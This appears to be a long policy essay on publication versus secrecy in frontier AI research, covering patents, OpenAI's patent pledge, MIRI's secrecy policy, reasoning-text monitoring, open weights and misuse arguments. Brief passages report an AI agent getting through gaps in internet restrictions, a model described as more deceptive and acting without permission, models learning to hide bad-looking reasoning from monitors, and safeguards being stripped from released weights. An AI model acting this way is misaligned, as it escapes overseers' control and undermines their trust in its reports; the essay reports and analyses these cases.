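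Google both patented and published the Transformer, but the timing suggests this doesn't prove that patents encourage companies to publish. Google published the paper in 2017, three years after *Alice*, and later became more secretive even though patents were still available. Patent law changed far too little between 2017 and 2023 to explain that shift. A better explanation is that a month's lead became more valuable after ChatGPT.

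### OpenAI's patents and pledge

OpenAI's founders promised to share any patents, but for years the company had a reputation for relying on trade secrets rather than patents. In August 2024 IPKat found that eleven OpenAI patents and applications had become public that year. Nine had already been granted, some only nine or ten months after filing. To get them quickly, OpenAI had given up some of the usual advantages of a slower application, which IPKat took as a sign that it wanted to be able to enforce the patents or use them in negotiations.

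*OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024), a commentary by the law firm MBHB, counted only 11 US patents granted to OpenAI as of October 2024, while Microsoft had received more than 1,800 in 2023 alone. OpenAI may also have had applications that were not yet public, because applications are usually published 18 months after filing.

The patents cover uses of language models, such as writing and editing text, producing images and code, and connecting a model to other software. Crouch quotes a pending claim on a system that uses a language model to edit text according to a user's instructions, and says the application doesn't appear to disclose any fundamentally new technology. IPKat calls the scope of the granted patents remarkably broad, but the claim it reproduces looks fairly easy to avoid. The claimed method includes starting from an empty text prompt and further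 training the model based on the text it has produced, so a rival that skips either step doesn't infringe that claim.

Most of these are features that customers can see, so OpenAI would have a reasonable chance of noticing a copy. Crouch thinks OpenAI probably relies on secrecy for its core technology, and says that AI companies commonly treat training data, training settings and architecture as trade secrets. The company can therefore patent what its products do while still withholding the information that was missing from the GPT-4 report. Its patent count would make it look more open, but rivals would learn little from the patents about how to build a frontier model.

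In October 2024 OpenAI promised to use its patents only defensively. The promise, in *Our approach to patents* (2025), is one sentence long and consists mostly of exceptions. It doesn't protect anyone who threatens or brings a claim against OpenAI, starts a proceeding, helps someone else do these things, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users".

MBHB's lawyers think the last exception could cover almost any competitor, since taking OpenAI's customers harms OpenAI, and suggest it might even cover critics. They add that a statement on a website isn't a contract, that OpenAI can change or withdraw it at any time, and that a buyer of the patents probably wouldn't have to honour it. Crouch points out that OpenAI doesn't define "defensively" either. He contrasts the pledge with IBM's from 2005, which named 500 patents and irrevocably promised not to assert them against open-source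 software.

MBHB may be too quick to treat the pledge as having no legal force. Lenarczyk and Aboy (2025), in *OpenAI's patent pledge*, examine it in light of a British dispute between Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech, the first in which a court analysed whether and how such pledges are enforceable. They conclude that the pledge's broad conditions and lack of clear time limits make it hard for other companies to rely on. This criticism is milder than MBHB's, but a cautious competitor would probably act the same way on either view.

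Lawyers interviewed for *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) saw a more practical purpose. They said OpenAI might be preparing for lawsuits from competitors and from patent-assertion entities, which are firms that make their money by suing over patents. OpenAI could countersue a competitor, but that doesn't work against a patent-assertion entity, which usually sells no products that could infringe OpenAI's patents.

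If OpenAI keeps the pledge as its words are ordinarily understood, it gives up most of the licence income its patents could bring. The pledge would be odd if the company expected that income to be large.

### Would stronger patents bring more publication?

The argument for stronger AI patents is that companies choose between secrecy and patents, so more reliable patents should lead more of them to disclose their methods. Mondaq's *USPTO And Federal Circuit Decisions Reveal Patent Eligibility Parameters For AI Use* similarly says that a company can keep a method confidential, or patent it if the law allows and then license it or stop competitors from using it. National Law Review's *Cause For Inventor Optimism For AI-Based Patent Applications After Recent USPTO Memoranda?* (2026) says that *Alice* made software patents more expensive to obtain and discouraged companies from applying. Patent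 lawyers benefit from more applications, but the claim is plausible.

There is also good evidence that publishing patents helps other inventors. Before late 2000, the American patent office kept applications secret until it granted them. A 1999 law introduced publication after 18 months, which made most patents public about two years sooner. Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu, in *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023), compared the affected American patents with European patents on the same inventions, which the law didn't affect. After the change, later inventors cited the American patents more often and sooner. Very similar patents became less common, which suggests that fewer companies were duplicating each other's research. Firms in fields with long waits for a grant, where the law made the most difference, also increased their research spending.

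But Hegde and colleagues studied inventions that companies had already decided to patent. Their results show what happens when those inventions become public earlier, and offer little evidence on whether stronger patent rights would lead companies to disclose inventions they now keep secret.

Judging by the invented figures for a training method, patent reform would do little to make frontier developers publish more. If Congress removed every doubt about eligibility and the patent was certain to survive in court, R would double from $0.3 million to $0.6 million, but the company needs $40 million for publishing to pay. Rivals who copied the method would still be hard to detect, could still change it slightly to avoid the patent, and might have switched to another method before the patent was granted. Reform would matter more where publishing nearly pays already, or where anyone can see the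 invention in the finished product, but frontier developers' most closely guarded methods aren't usually like that.

Stronger patents would also have drawbacks. If Google had enforced its Transformer patents, OpenAI and Meta might have needed its permission to sell their main products, and Google could have refused. University groups would have had little protection, because American patent law has almost no exemption for research. People could have learned from the paper but couldn't safely have built on it, and letting others build on research is much of the reason for wanting companies to publish. It would be especially bad if patents restricted a method that makes models safer, which shared licences (discussed later) are meant to prevent.

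Lawsuits are also slow. Dental Monitoring sued Align in November 2022 and lost its appeal in July 2026. Two more appeals over the same set of patents were before the same court. A frontier developer can pay for years of litigation more easily than a start-up or a university can.

The disclosure the public gets in return for a patent may be limited. IPKat notes that a patent needn't include a model's code, and that OpenAI's patents describe architecture and training only in broad terms. A patent can also be valid without any test results, whereas a good research paper reports what the researchers tried, how well it worked and often what failed. Some companies tell their engineers to avoid looking at other firms' patents, because American courts can triple the damages for deliberate infringement. Even with stronger patent rights, a developer could patent the general idea behind a training method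 and keep secret the data and settings that make it work well.

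## The case for keeping frontier research secret

People defend secrecy at frontier developers for three main reasons. Some think nobody will pay for expensive research if rivals can copy it immediately. Some fear that certain methods help attackers more than defenders. Others worry that publishing methods makes them available to developers who are less careful or who work for hostile governments. These reasons justify keeping different things secret, and for different lengths of time.

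### Paying for the research

Since patents do little to protect training methods, a developer relies mostly on secrecy to recover what it spends on them. Suppose a company spends $500 million on finding a better method, much of it on experiments that fail (the figures are invented). If it publishes the method, a rival can skip the failures and get it working for $50 million. Competition then pushes prices down until neither company earns much more than it costs to run the models, so the company never recovers its $500 million and loses far more than the rival. Investors who expect this won't fund the research, and nobody gets the method. The research is worth funding if the company can keep the method secret for a year and earn an extra $600 million from it.

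If the commercial argument is right, forcing companies to publish everything would lead them to do less research, leaving them with less to publish. The publication rule doesn't account for this effect because it treats the research as already done.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about AI systems that could speed up AI research. Of the 20 who took a clear position, half expected companies to keep these systems for internal use and a fifth expected a public release. Researchers mentioned competitive advantage as a reason for keeping them internal in 12 interviews, limited computing power in ten, and security or the spread of dangerous capabilities in six. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million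 in researchers' salaries, which would make it wasteful to use that power to serve customers. The interviews were more about models than papers, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the counts are a rough guide at best.

Ten interviews included the counterargument that companies can't hold back their best models because they need revenue and investors. But this pressure gives companies little reason to publish their research, since investors can judge a product by its sales without reading how it works.

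The commercial argument justifies secrecy only until the company has recovered its costs, so it supports an embargo better than permanent secrecy. It also fails when the company would have done the research without secrecy. Google funded the Transformer and published it, although Google had a large advertising business to fund its research and nobody was yet making much money from chatbots.

### Methods that help attackers

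Publishing a dangerous finding often helps defenders as well as attackers, but it works badly when the repair is slow or impossible. A researcher who discovers a flaw in a program normally tells its maker privately, waits for a repair and then publishes, so that users know to install it. But if someone published a fast way to break common encryption, an attacker could use it the same day, while banks and governments might need years to replace their systems. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* mentions concern that models good at both mathematics and hacking could threaten cryptography.

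Most capability research helps defenders as well as attackers. A technique that makes training a third cheaper helps both the people who write malicious software and the people who detect it, and a criminal who reads the paper still can't afford to train a frontier model. The misuse argument for secrecy is much stronger for a few narrow kinds of work, such as ways of stripping the safeguards from a model, or training data on dangerous pathogens. It is also usually a better reason to restrict access to a finished model than to withhold the method behind it, since the model is what an attacker can use.

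### Keeping methods from other developers

The strategic argument covers much more, because the feared harm comes from another developer building a powerful system, and general training methods are what that developer needs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that better algorithms were reducing the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of roughly three each year. At that rate, two years of unshared progress are equal to about a tenfold increase in computing power. Aschenbrenner thought American companies were then working out the methods that would lead to human-level AI, and guarding them so poorly that China could easily steal them. He also argued that a secure lead would give American developers time to solve safety problems before a rival caught up.

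The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, had made a more drastic version of the argument six years earlier. MIRI studied alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 update: our new research directions* that MIRI would keep most results internal unless its staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

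Soares explained the danger with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic computes upper and lower bounds for each result. It makes calculations more trustworthy without making them faster, so an alignment idea of this kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but the people who developed image recognition depended on it. MIRI couldn't tell which example its ideas would resemble, and it might take years to find out. It could publish an idea later if it waited, but it couldn't withdraw one that was already public.

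MIRI's researchers also said they had been avoiding promising ideas for fear of where those ideas might lead. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. This evidence is informal and comes from people who liked the policy, but most discussions of secrecy miss this benefit. Some of the other reasons for the policy had nothing to do with danger. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and Soares doubted that many outsiders would use them.

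He expected secrecy to make it substantially harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism. MIRI also had no product to protect, so it would have published if it had followed the publication rule. Its secrecy is therefore fairly good evidence that some people believe the strategic argument and don't just find it convenient.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed MIRI's secrecy policy partly because it would show others the consequences of such a step, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). In late 2020, MIRI said the research it had kept secret had largely failed, and by the time of its *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (2024) it was turning to policy and public outreach. Outsiders still can't tell whether secrecy contributed to the failure, or whether the ideas were ever dangerous.

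Aschenbrenner and MIRI would keep secrets from different people. Aschenbrenner wanted American companies to press ahead and keep their methods from China, while MIRI worried about anyone who might build advanced AI carelessly, including American companies. Both positions assume that whoever holds the secret is more careful than whoever would otherwise get it, which is open to doubt when the holder is a frontier developer. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an AI agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

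### How the reasons mix

OpenAI's founders had several of these reasons in mind from the start. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in a 2016 email that "it's totally OK to not share the science" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Amodei and Altman Got the AI Gate They Wanted*, 2026). He argued that sharing everything could help someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build an unsafe AI, but he thought openness was the right policy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI likewise predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

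OpenAI gave safety reasons for secrecy before it had anything to sell. By March 2023 it had products to sell, and it cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding GPT-4's details. It has since become more secretive. In October 2026 it published hundreds of results from a model without disclosing even the model's name.

OpenAI's treatment of reasoning text is an even clearer case of mixed motives. In September 2024 it released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI showed users only a summary, citing user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of trouble. The monitoring argument is serious because a model trained to produce acceptable-looking reasoning may learn to leave out whatever looks bad, and the text then stops being useful as a warning. The company should therefore avoid training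 the reasoning this way, but the raw text may then contain things that users shouldn't see. The competitive concern is distillation, in which rivals train their own models on the text and get some of the ability cheaply.

Monitoring only requires OpenAI to avoid training the model's raw reasoning and to keep the worst of it from ordinary users. Competition, unlike monitoring, explains why outside researchers shouldn't read it, and events since then fit that reading. DeepSeek showed its R1 model's reasoning in full in January 2025, and within weeks OpenAI was giving users more detailed summaries, though still not the raw text. When OpenAI released mathematical results in October 2026, it published ten summaries of how the model had approached selected problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Its own advisers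 had suggested releasing all the prompts and the reasoning, ČT24 reported in *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*.

Governments can have mixed reasons too. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. It feared that the wrong people would use the model for hacking, but it also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

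### OpenAI's unreleased mathematician

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the company tries out its models on unsolved research problems while still developing them. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one such model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its best public model. About 10,000 copies worked on the problem for 88 hours, and OpenAI described the result on a press call before publishing the proof, as The Next Web reported.

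OpenAI says it began this effort only after hearing that Anthropic had solved a problem of the same rank, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The two companies were competing for credit, much as university groups do, and in this case competition led OpenAI to publish sooner.

Two weeks later OpenAI said the model had solved more than 100 other open problems, but didn't say which ones or when it would publish the solutions. It also set up an advisory group of well-known mathematicians. The members are unpaid and may criticise OpenAI publicly, but they don't advise it on how fast to proceed (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*). The group urged AI companies to publish results promptly and to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares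 summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. It also released estimates of the computing power used and the number of problems it had tried, about 4,000. It did not release the model, its name or, according to most reports, the prompts. However, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a line from the prompt in *New Math from OpenAI*, so at least part of it became public. He also reports that OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts.

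On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and released two of them immediately. The third is a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics underlying particle physics. OpenAI gave it to five chosen physicists, who will decide what to do with it. They want to be convinced that the proof is correct before they release it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

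Mathematicians have objected to AI companies' work for different reasons. In an open letter quoted by Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, twenty-five of them complained that companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release of over 700 files a demonstration of power, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. These critics would have liked OpenAI to publish more slowly, or not to do the work at all. The advisory group, by contrast, disapproves of companies using closed models on advanced problems because they could leave everyone else in the field behind.

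The complaint about secrecy is better supported than the complaint about volume. OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof both as a paper and in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the two versions didn't match. Hansen thinks the Lean version is probably a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Outsiders could discover the mismatch because OpenAI had released both versions, but nobody outside the selected group can do the same for Yang–Mills.

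Secrecy at AI companies also spreads to the researchers around them. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, complains in *Getting Access* that the chosen physicists are keeping the proof for their own use. He adds that some sessions at a recent workshop were for academics only, because participants feared that people from the AI companies would take their ideas and develop them with better models. Part of this is hearsay, but the fear is easy to understand. Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who had been working on related problems, says it is still unclear whether researchers who used AI tools unknowingly helped the model reach its solution first. OpenAI denies drawing on his unpublished work.

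Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that OpenAI publishes because humanity deserves fundamental knowledge and the company shouldn't withhold major discoveries. Asked whether it had more of them unpublished, he said, "We do. Of course." (TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz* reports both remarks.) OpenAI also says it will keep testing its most advanced models on mathematics because AI could give researchers new tools.

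Commercial interests easily explain the overall pattern. Publishing a theorem is very good advertising and teaches rivals almost nothing about training a model, so B is large and L is close to zero. L would be much larger for the model itself. But someone worried only about misuse might also have published the theorem and withheld the model, since most theorems are harmless and the model may not be. Concern about misuse has a harder time explaining why the name was withheld, because an attacker couldn't do anything with it.

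### Telling the motives apart

A company that profits from secrecy can always claim to be protecting the public. Tech Trenches accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of warning about open weights, Chinese laboratories and Meta's releases but never about the models he sells. The post is a polemic, and it also describes him warning about Anthropic's own Mythos.

A company's financial motive for keeping research secret doesn't determine whether its stated reasons are sound. A method for breaking encryption would be dangerous to publish even if its owner were profiting from it. When outsiders can examine a company's argument for secrecy, they can ignore its motives. Often they can't examine it, because the evidence is in the research the company withheld. They then have to decide how much to believe the company, and its motives are relevant to that decision.

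Suppose that, before learning whether a company withheld a method, outsiders think there is a 20% chance that the method is dangerous (again, the numbers are invented). If secrecy is profitable, the company might withhold 95% of its dangerous methods and 90% of its harmless ones. Learning that it withheld this one should then raise the outsiders' estimate only to 21%. If secrecy loses money, the company might withhold 60% of its dangerous methods but only 5% of its harmless ones, and the estimate should rise to 75%. So a decision to withhold is most informative when the company gives something up by doing so.

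OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra comes fairly close to a case of a company putting safety ahead of its commercial interest. In a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI gave up a product when Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had the better model. But an unreliable product can lose customers as well as cause harm, and Altman described the decision as normal business because the model wouldn't have served users well.

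Fear of misuse is a reason to keep a method from the public, but not from a trusted evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to some of its internal material. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, says that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any removals affect its conclusions. If OpenAI mostly asked for embarrassing results to be removed, that would be good evidence that it was protecting its reputation.

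Another test of a company's motive for secrecy is whether it publishes a method once its main competitors have found it themselves. By then the commercial reason for hiding the method is mostly gone, but publishing it could still let criminals learn and misuse it. A company that publishes at that point was probably protecting its lead.

The commercial and strategic motives are the hardest to tell apart, since both are reasons to keep general methods from competitors. How a company uses its lead is better evidence of its motive. Aschenbrenner valued a lead partly because it would allow time for safety work. A company that keeps its methods secret for that reason should sometimes be willing to use up part of its lead by delaying a model it could sell at a profit.

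## The case for publishing openly

When a company withholds its research, outsiders have to take its claims on trust. Supporters of open publication argue that science should let other people check a result, find its errors and build on it. They also worry about what happens when only a few companies understand an important technology.

Outside review can make a developer answer questions that most developers can ignore, as it did with DeepSeek's R1 model. DeepSeek released a preprint about R1 in January 2025 and then submitted the work to *Nature*, which published it that September. Peer review was very unusual for a major language model. The eight referees asked for more detail about the data and about safety, and raised the suspicion that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied that it hadn't deliberately copied OpenAI's reasoning text, though the web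 pages it used contained some material written by AI. It also put the cost of R1's own training at about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, though referees can't verify a figure like that from a manuscript.

Other researchers also used the method. R1 learned by attempting problems with checkable answers, and the training reinforced whatever had led to correct ones. Within days of the preprint, a group at Berkeley reproduced a small version of the effect on a number puzzle with about $30 of computing power. In March 2025 Zichen Liu and colleagues found a fault in the training formula. The formula divided the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so a long wrong answer was penalized less per word than a short one, and wrong answers tended to grow longer. They published a corrected formula that anyone could use. If DeepSeek had kept the method secret, its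 own staff would have had to notice the fault, and nobody else would have gained from the correction.

The argument about power is that companies with exclusive knowledge of a technology are hard to hold to account. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, note that openness lets outsiders see which projects a laboratory is working on, which they must know before they can judge whether the projects are safe or ethical. Some also think full openness would slow a race between developers, a claim discussed later.

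In June 2026 The Information reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, wanted academics to publish more open research because frontier developers were publishing less. But publication spreads knowledge more evenly than power, because a university that reads how to train a frontier model still can't afford to do it, while the richest developers can read everyone's papers and have the computers to use them.

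### Open weights and published methods

Releasing the weights does more to reduce that inequality, because users can run the model without paying to train it. But a company can release weights without publishing its methods, as Meta did when it released Llama 4 without a technical report. DeepSeek released R1's weights and explained how it trained the model, but did not release the training data.

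Researchers can use a model's weights to study its internal workings, but they can't learn from the weights which decisions made the model good, or whether the test questions were in its training data. A student who wants to learn how to train models needs the methods. So the claim that research builds on itself depends mostly on publishing methods, while the claim about power depends more on releasing weights.

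Different kinds of publication help different people to do harm. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication matters most to people who can apply a piece of knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. A new scientific idea is most valuable to experts who nearly had it already. Code helps less skilled users, and model weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

### The lesson from computer security

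Supporters of openness often cite computer security, a field that used to rely heavily on secrecy. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the change to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military code should remain safe even if the enemy got hold of the whole system. Security researchers now use "security by obscurity" to criticize designs that rely mainly on nobody knowing how they work.

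Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design makes an attacker's job harder, but they object to relying on it, because an attacker may still find the flaw and the people who would have reported it can't examine the design. This is why the American standards agency, NIST, chooses encryption methods through contests in which every entrant must publish its full design. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a leading candidate for encryption that quantum computers couldn't defeat. Finding the weakness during the contest was much better than finding it after banks had adopted the method.

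Hall and colleagues cite Schneier's warning that open code is safer only when people study it and its developers fix faults promptly. Software companies have made this more likely by inviting reports of flaws and often paying for them, but AI companies have been slower to do so. According to Hall and colleagues, the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find them, and some researchers have faced demands to remove parts of their findings.

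Hall and colleagues also answer the commercial objection by pointing to the software industry. Software companies used to warn that transparency would destroy their trade secrets and their reason to innovate, but the industry has done well anyway. That is reassuring about publishing flaws and security designs, but it is weaker evidence about training methods. A software company can reveal how it encrypts messages and still have plenty to sell, while a frontier developer's methods may be most of its advantage.

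The analogy fails when a flaw needs repair. A software maker can write a patch and send it to its users, often automatically. A developer that sells access through an API can add a filter or withdraw the model. Neither step affects copies of the weights that people have already downloaded, and the owners of those copies can remove the safeguards with further training. Meta lost control of the weights of its first Llama model in 2023, when it offered them to approved researchers and somebody soon posted them online.

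Some releases in security have also been impossible to undo. Companies and public bodies once published "anonymised" records, such as the viewing histories of Netflix customers, and researchers then showed that they could identify some of the people in them. Experts had already voiced doubts, but organisations took the risk seriously only after these demonstrations. Hall and colleagues rightly count this as a success for open research, but nobody could take the data back. Open weights are more like these records than like a faulty program, which can be patched after release.

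Publishing a test of a model can also make the test less useful, because developers can then train models to pass it. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security. A developer might reasonably keep some safety test questions private while publishing how it wrote them and how it scores the answers.

### Evidence from mice and wartime patents

The best evidence on whether openness produces more research comes from outside AI. In the 1990s DuPont controlled patents on ways of engineering two kinds of laboratory mice: oncomice, which are prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice, which let researchers switch off a gene in a chosen tissue. DuPont wanted rights over later discoveries made with the mice, and Cre-lox mice were hard to obtain. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that gave academics much easier access to both.

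Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, treated the agreements as a natural experiment. They counted how often later papers cited the article that had introduced each mouse, before and after the agreements, and compared this with the trend for mice that the agreements didn't affect. These were mostly "knock-out" mice, whose patent the University of Utah had never enforced.

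In early estimates based on 2,223 articles, the team found that citations rose by about 21%, or roughly four a year for an article with the average number of citations. The gain was about 15% in the first few years and 32% later. In the first few years, citations from senior authors who had never cited the article before rose by about 19%, but citations from those who had cited it did not clearly rise.

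The research also became more varied. Papers that introduced a new subject keyword to the work on a given mouse rose by 25%, while other papers showed no clear change. New keywords normally become rarer as an article ages and later work covers familiar ground, according to the American Economic Association's *Openness agreements led to a burst of novel research*. The published study found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice, though a defender of strong patents would expect one.

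The articles describing the mice had been public all along. The change was that academics could get the animals and use them without owing DuPont anything. The result is therefore better evidence for releasing weights and code on easy terms than for publishing papers. It also can't show whether companies would keep paying for research that rivals could copy, because 97.5% of the citing papers had at least one author at a public institution.

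A wartime programme provides a way to test the effects of secrecy itself. From 1940 the US patent office ordered the owners of more than 11,000 patent applications to keep their inventions secret, under threat of fines and prison. It lifted nearly all the remaining orders in November 1945. Secrecy could therefore last years for an invention filed early in the war, but only a few months for one filed in 1945. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) compared secret patents with others from the same technical class and year, then examined how the difference between them changed with shorter periods of secrecy.

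Among patent owners without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. Gross found no effect in the full sample. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, which may be why their patents show no loss. The missing citations would mainly have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and the difference then faded. Secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on work for a few years without causing the inventions to be permanently forgotten.

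Gross also found that companies with a high share of secret patents tended to leave the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. This probably doesn't carry over to AI, because a secrecy order could stop a company from selling its invention as well as describing it. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents, for example, appeared in Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 product catalogues. A frontier developer can keep a training method secret and still sell the resulting model immediately.

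People who favour secrecy can also cite Gross, because the secrecy orders worked. Technical words that first appeared in the secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945, when the patent office was lifting the orders.

Both studies support the view that outsiders do useful work when they get access, some of which wouldn't happen otherwise. How much of this applies to AI depends largely on cost, since university laboratories can afford mice but not frontier training runs. R1's method was easy to build on because it also worked in a $30 experiment. If a method's benefits only appear in models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, publishing it will mostly help the few companies that can afford to try it.

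### Companies that gain from openness

Some companies publish research or release weights because they benefit from doing so. Under the publication rule, L × V is small for a company that is behind, because it has little lead to lose. B may be large, because openness brings users, recruits and standing that the company would struggle to get otherwise. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made a similar argument in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He thought that secrecy gave only a temporary advantage in a fast-moving field, that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and that engineers found it rewarding to see others follow their work. Few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek before it released R1, but a few weeks later it was one of the best-known AI companies in the world.

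Other companies profit from open models because they sell something that people use with them. Economists call such products complements, and when one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. Alibaba rents out computing power, so it can earn money when customers run a free model on its machines. Konwinski's proposal may be sincere, but companies that build products on other people's models would also gain from more open research.

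By 2026, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Xiaomi were making many of the strongest open-weight models, though these still trailed the best closed ones. Releasing weights suits these companies because foreign businesses, which may hesitate to send their data to a Chinese company's servers, can download a model and run it on their own.

Meta made the commercial case most fully, in a 2024 essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He wrote that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so releasing Llama didn't undercut its income as it would for a company that sold access. He also wanted Meta never to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's phones. If outside developers adopted Llama, their improvements and tools would make it cheaper for Meta to use.

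A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, citing safety. In 2026 Meta didn't release the weights of Muse Spark, Llama's successor, though it later released Muse Glimmer with open weights. Outsiders can't tell how much of the change was due to safety. But by then Meta was spending enormous sums on AI, and the more a company spends on a model, the more it has to gain from being the only one that can offer it.

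Companies keep this kind of openness only as long as it benefits them commercially. If DeepSeek or Moonshot took the lead, V would rise for them as it did for OpenAI, and under the publication rule they would release less. Alibaba already offers some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, only through an API. Universities and small companies that depend on free models rely on a commercial strategy that their suppliers can drop with the next release.

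### When publication helps attackers

Supporters of openness usually respond to concerns about misuse by arguing that attackers would have found a published method anyway and that defenders need to study it. Hall and colleagues add that security researchers have long defended encrypted messaging and the anonymous browsing network Tor, even though criminals use them, because the same features protect journalists and dissidents.

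Shevlane and Dafoe examined whether these replies work for AI. They described the argument over GPT-2, in which both sides used terms from computer security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI for delaying the release of a model that he didn't consider dangerous. When his own team released a similar model in full, he accepted that such models had dangers and argued that those dangers were a reason for openness.

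In their framework, publication helps attackers only if they couldn't have got the knowledge another way and can use it. It helps defenders under the same two conditions, but only if a good defence also exists and people can put it in place. Publishing software flaws works well because they usually meet these extra conditions, but other kinds of knowledge often don't meet them.

| Published knowledge | Possible defence | Putting it in place |
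|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | A patch, often ready within weeks | Automatic updates |
| How to make a building's master key from an ordinary key | Give up master keys | Replace the locks by hand |
| How to fake a familiar voice | Stop trusting voices on the phone | Millions of people change a habit |
| How to enrich uranium | No adequate defence | Not applicable |

Criminals have used a faked voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which is too useful and too old for anyone to remove. Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse works the same way, because AI imitates people and so exploits ordinary social habits.

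Detection helps less than one might hope. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news, found that when they discarded the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. A propagandist could do the same with a public detector. Where the main defender is a company with its own AI researchers, such as Facebook, that company could probably have worked out the method without the paper.

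Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reasoned from examples and did not count cases, and they wrote in 2020, thinking mainly of fake text and voices. Their conclusion applies less well to models that find software flaws, because defenders can patch those flaws. But defenders need time to write the patches, so a developer would do better to give them the model first.

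They also rejected the common excuse that someone else will publish the same thing soon. If every group reasons that way, everything gets published, including work they would all have preferred to withhold. In their view, researchers should instead ask what they would want the whole field to do. Two students at Brown University had rebuilt GPT-2 and released it to show that withholding it was futile. By this reasoning, the students showed only that withholding a model fails without the cooperation of people like them.

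These arguments don't justify secrecy in general. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress, and accepted that these could outweigh some extra misuse. For most capability research, such as a paper on cheaper training, the misuse argument is weak and other researchers benefit considerably.

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest in an appendix that their framework also covers people who use a technology carelessly, which is closer to what MIRI feared. If the danger comes from a fault in the technology, researchers can delay publication until they have fixed it, or publish so that others can help. A method that only makes models more capable has no fault to fix, and a careless developer can use it as soon as it is public. Publishing such a method could protect against this only by leading to better research on how to make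 these models safe.

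## The case for sharing safety research and withholding capability research

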